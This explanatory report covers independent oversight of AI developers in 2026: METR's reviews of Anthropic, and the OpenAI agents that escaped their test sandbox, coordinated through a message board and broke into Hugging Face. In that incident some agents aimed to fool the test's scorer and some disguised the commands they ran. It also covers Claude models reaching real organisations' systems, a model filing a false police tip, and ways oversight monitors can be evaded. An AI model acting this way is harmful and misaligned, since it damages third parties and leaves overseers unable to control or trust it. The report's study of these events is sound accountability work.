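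The July incident has made realistic testing harder. The live internet is the most convincing setting for a hacking test, but an agent can hurt somebody there. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These precautions are sensible, but a model may recognise a closed network as a test more easily.

### Whether oversight will get harder

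Two months before the incident, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined the broader problem, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. It identified four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. It concluded that current methods largely work on today's models but depend on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. It described more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, and judged that newer methods weren't ready to make up for the loss.

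The experts disagreed about how bad this would be. They differed partly on whether developers will switch to models that reason without producing text, and whether monitoring a model's actions would then be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, which is much the same question as the one about Mythos 5.1.

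A model's written reasoning can mislead overseers. In one incident in Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable, so the company's monitoring program would probably have missed the problem. Written reasoning is still one of the strongest sources of evidence overseers have, and they would lose it if developers switched to models that reason without producing text. UK AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on.

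### What AISI can and cannot demand

AISI gets more access to models than most outsiders do. Developers let it test some models before release and with safeguards off, and for the October study it could read the full written reasoning of all the models. But no statute gives it the right to test a model, inspect the training data or delay a release, so its access depends on what each company agrees to. For the cheating study in July, for example, it did not have the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

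In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI first. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The decision may be partly because Anthropic had paused some external hacking tests after the summer's incidents. AISI did test Mythos 5.1 for its October study, but customers were already using the model, so the results could not affect the decision to release it.

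Both organisations also have a stake in how people interpret the July incident. Anthropic benefits if the newer models' good behaviour comes from its training. AISI designed the test that went wrong, so it has some reason to emphasise the model's conduct over its own errors, although it has been open about them. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review.

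## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and other developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It will review AISI's transcripts of the July incident. Like AISI, it gets inside access to a company only if the company agrees. Anthropic has agreed several times since 2025, on terms that have kept changing, so METR's reviews are good evidence of how much a developer will let an outsider see and publish.

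In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and described its work on them as informal pilots, but its later reviews went much further.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Review the text before publication |
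| May 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | Each company's best internal models and private information about their use | Redact its own private information, or leave silently |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit the text |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
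| November 2026 | How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information |

The terms did not loosen steadily. No company had the right to approve the May report, but Anthropic could have vetoed the October review.

### The pilot report of 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successors. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

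Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and other private evidence. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. If raters penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

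Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is a strong argument for outside review, because Anthropic's own staff had apparently not checked the point carefully until METR asked.

METR's checks had limits too. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute for the newer model.

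Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also assessed Anthropic's redactions at the company's request and found them small and reasonable. An earlier draft listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the others.

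METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing. METR also considered Anthropic's success in auditing games weak evidence that the company would catch a subtle or rare flaw, because the flaws planted in those games were broad and easy to trigger.

### Right conclusion, poor evidence

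METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and explained how the reviews differed. This practice is useful because a company could otherwise fix its report in response to criticism without the public learning what was wrong with the original.

In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. Much of the argument relied on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the wording poor and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long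 before it replaced the researchers.

METR wrote that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough.

METR's tests are becoming less useful. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tests to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and on a little extra information from Anthropic.

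When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. As models become too capable for the tests that outsiders can afford to build, outsiders depend more on the developer's data. METR drafted the summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### Four companies and a silent exit

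All of those reviews concerned a particular model or a report that Anthropic had written. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to also assess whole companies at regular intervals. This makes sense because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a first attempt at this kind of evaluation in February and March 2026. Each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

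METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The four companies could not approve or block the report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left at any point before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

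METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Each choice is small and defensible, but they all favour the companies, and readers can't judge their combined effect.

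METR has since done closer work at OpenAI too. With the research group Redwood Research, it spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR has also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

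### The October review of misalignment

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe in high-stakes settings from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as "low". The Next Web noted that this was up from "very low" in February. METR reviewed this part of the report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",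 and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

This is weak reassurance because it fades as models become more capable. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable one may not be, even if its training is just as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. To its credit, it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change. This doesn't show that the veto was harmless, since an evaluator may soften a draft it knows the company can block.

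### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's longest engagement, from 12 August to 29 October, began before that review and ended after it. METR staff worked at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up AI development. If the effect is large, the time between new models could keep shrinking, and everyone responsible for safety would have less time to respond.

The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which included data on each phase of training, compute, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. (Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also criticised Anthropic's estimates of biological risk.) Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's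 systems or its unreleased models. METR hadn't asked to try the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, where the goal can be stated clearly and the result checked. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

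The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, then compared the slopes:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

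The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier pace. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if Anthropic's older models were really improving by 13.5 points a year and the benchmarks understated it, the factor would be only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

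Unreleased internal models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Outsiders who follow only product launches would have missed this evidence.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

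| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Increase | Part due to AI, if 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 |

The 80 per cent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. But even if it were true, it would be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company as a whole, because work that AI doesn't speed up still takes as long as before. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, the overall gain would be

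1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait weeks for the training run.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. The result seems to have surprised METR. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects METR's expectations.

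### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had already said it believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR had read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

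METR is right about this. 1.97 is 1.5 per cent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally have pictured a figure like 1.5, and would not have guessed that the company thought the true figure might already be above 2.

METR's later estimate of about 2 doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. That estimate is for October, and it compares the current pace with an earlier period when researchers were already using some AI, while Anthropic's public statement compared its pace with having no AI at all. The two numbers could differ a good deal even if both were correct.

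The figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had judged for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, as it had with the one for novel biological weapons, but this time an outsider had seen enough to disagree publicly.

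### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment. The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, the public can read that METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but cannot see what METR examined to reach that view.

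Under an approach METR set out in October, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR used that right, and listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, but METR still wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

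Anthropic said it redacted confidential details that might help its competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason.

The argument has some force. If the danger is that AI development is speeding up, publishing the methods that speed it up would make it worse. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR had reviewed Anthropic's redactions in 2025 and found them justified, but in November it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

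Full publication might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. More readers might still have helped interpret it.

Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The result would have been useful because companies often cite their spending on safety, and outsiders have almost no way to test those claims.

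### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR is not a meaningful check and finds the comparison to bank supervisors absurd.

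METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

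Gyges also questions METR's funding. METR relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits that this is impossible to prove.

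METR's record counts against the strongest version of this concern, that Anthropic controls METR. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In October, it called the company's risk report far from adequate, and in November it said the company's public account of its own acceleration was less informative than it should have been. Subtler effects are harder to rule out, and METR admits to some of them.

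The objections about size and power seem stronger. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges' count from press reports, and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic gave details of its offer in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it. These arrangements address some of what Gyges says about money and, if more evaluators join, about numbers. They don't address power, because Anthropic still chooses the evaluators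 and sets the terms.

### Bank supervisors and auditors

Amodei's comparison is worth taking seriously, if only because it shows what is missing. The table uses American rules for banks and listed companies.

| | Bank supervisor | Company auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The agency, in some cases from compulsory fees on banks | The company under audit | Donors, while Anthropic supplies free tokens |
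| Access to records | A legal right | A company needs an audit by law, and the auditor can refuse a clean opinion without the records | Whatever Anthropic agrees to |
| Power over the company | Can order changes and impose fines | Can refuse a clean opinion or resign | None |
| Duty to report | Reports to the agency, mostly in secret | Publishes an opinion, and must take some unremedied illegal acts to the securities regulator | None in law, but METR publishes its findings |

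METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an auditor, who is paid by the company under audit. It also tells the public far more than a bank supervisor does, because the results of bank examinations are mostly confidential. But METR can't make Anthropic do anything. A supervisor who finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it, even if the public never hears about it, while METR can only publish the findings that Anthropic doesn't redact.

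Evaluators with legal powers could still lose their independence. People who work beside a company's staff every day may well come to share the staff's views, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Some bills now before Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have authority that METR lacks but face the same social pressure.

Auditors also check a company's accounts against detailed, agreed standards, an advantage that no law about access would give AI evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay written before the November assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argues that AI safety has nothing comparable. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure that risk. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, and that outside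 investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

### What the public gets to see

Developers disclose less than they used to. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness out of 100. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The index doesn't measure how safe the models are.

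Cotra gives three reasons to publish the evidence behind a risk assessment. Rival companies learn safety methods from each other mostly through public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists who wouldn't profit from faster development can join the discussion. And outsiders can judge whether an evaluator did its job well, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

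All three are good reasons, but they conflict with Anthropic's reason for the redactions, since a rival that can learn safety methods from a report can also learn how to build models faster. One option is to show the evidence to people who aren't rivals. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could then read it without handing it to other developers, though they would need help interpreting data that had left both METR and Anthropic unsure.

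## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and who investigated it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. No public body was responsible for finding out why. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study part of what had happened. METR usually agrees its terms with a developer before anything has gone wrong, but this invitation came after the break-in.

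### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. OpenAI learned about a week later that its own agents were responsible. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
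| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
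| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents could install software from an internal server but weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. They used the server to pass messages, then reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. They entered Hugging Face's systems with login details that other people had accidentally made public, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

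Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company knew then that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were. Other firms were affected too. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal Labs' technology chief had confirmed that one of the company's customers was hacked.

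OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know this in early July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert two days earlier concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff didn't connect it with Hugging Face until they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI noticed the activity well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

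A week later, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first would probably not have guessed the second. The distinction mattered commercially because, according to Axios, OpenAI was then seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model.

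### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They talked to nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

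OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they were after the test's answers. Some of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

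Removing impossible tasks might therefore have helped prevent the break-in, and so might training that doesn't reward a model for getting a pass by any means. Hiding the answers better would not have helped, because the agents already had them. OpenAI reported that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

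METR's evidence for the motive was mostly the agents' written reasoning, which was far too long for people to read in full. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made errors that METR missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. METR did not catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

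In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments. METR saw no sign that agents had rewritten their records on a larger scale before 13 July, but couldn't rule it out after that, when the agents had deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI also set limits on the work. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. These left out:

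- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were any good
- the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July

METR couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR said its report noted any other redactions that were important to the conclusions.

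OpenAI was more generous in other ways. At first it planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and handed over a much fuller set. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

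### What an air accident investigator can do

An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes whether or not the airline wants it to.

| | NTSB after an air crash | METR after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Why it investigates | The law requires it | OpenAI asked |
| Who sets the questions | The board | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
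| Evidence | The airline must preserve wreckage and recordings, and the board can issue subpoenas | Whatever OpenAI supplied |
| Control of the report | The board | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| What follows | The transport department must answer its recommendations | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to act |

The NTSB can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, so its advantage over METR is mostly in getting evidence and publishing conclusions. It also depends on industry for expertise. Manufacturers and airlines send engineers to help establish the facts, but the board keeps them out of its analysis. A public investigator of AI accidents could work the same way, and would have to, since few people outside the developers know how these systems are built. It would still face more evidence than people could read, and might have to trust one AI model to report on another.

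The US government had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. One of its investigations covered a Chinese group's theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's systems. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025.

Other public bodies had narrower powers. The FBI can investigate a hack as a crime, but the main federal hacking law is aimed at intentional break-ins, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended this one. California requires developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state, though it isn't obvious that this one met the definition. The European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general investigated under general law. None of these bodies had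 a duty to find out why the agents behaved as they did and publish the answer.

METR has proposed a voluntary substitute. After the break-in, it called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to a deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. This would be an improvement, but a company that didn't want to know about its incidents could log only a few of them.

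### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. It stopped them all that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built them, had left them connected.

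The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In one of them, Claude had accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. It therefore missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling files for METR's outside review, which had not yet begun.

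Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first picked out those with signs of internet access, 9.2 million or about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is reassuring up to a point. If a search catches any given incident with probability *r*, it will catch all four known ones with probability *r*⁴. For *r* = 0.47, this is

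0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

So a search that missed about half of all incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again is a weaker test. The search was far larger than the first one, but no one can tell from its size how much it overlooked.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and noted that its newest model had stopped after it identified the target as real. When researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on with the attack, so the good behaviour may have been luck. The company now thinks that the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic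 published this correction voluntarily, but both companies' first accounts, which are the ones most people read, were too favourable in some respect.

For these incidents, Anthropic gave METR better terms than OpenAI had given it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts outside the dates of the incidents. It also allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

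### A false tip to the police

Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, which did not involve hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page for collecting information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip.

Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A search for break-ins might not have found this case, since the model had only filled in a public form.

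### Looking, finding and telling

Outsiders usually hear about incidents like these only if the developer looks for them, finds them and then discloses them. OpenAI saw some of the warning signs in May and June but didn't investigate them far enough. Anthropic looked only after a rival's announcement gave it a reason to, and then missed a case. The Philadelphia police couldn't have known that an AI company was behind the tip until Anthropic told them.

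There are exceptions. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, and it might eventually have identified them without help, because its investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The UK AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 during its own test. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki, an episode the company had apparently chosen not to disclose. Outside researchers inferred from the evidence they found that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down.

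In fairness to both companies, no law clearly required most of what they published. OpenAI released a 37-page report, described the incident at a security conference and let outsiders read its agents' unedited reasoning. Anthropic told organisations about attacks they had never noticed and published the transcript of its most worrying case. A company that disclosed less would have looked better this summer. It is quite possible that other developers have had similar incidents and either not searched for them or kept quiet, and nobody can tell from the public record which companies did so and which had nothing to report.

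### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had begun investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the suit's two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices.

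Public nuisance law fits a case like this because the state can sue without waiting for a particular victim to do so. California has used it against products before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers, finding no proof that their marketing had led to unnecessary prescriptions.

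OpenAI's timeline should help the state show that the company had been warned. Harm to the public may be harder to prove, because the damage so far was to a few companies, and the attacks on infrastructure and institutions that Bonta warns of haven't happened yet. The case also tests Dickinson's view that judges can extend general law to new technology.

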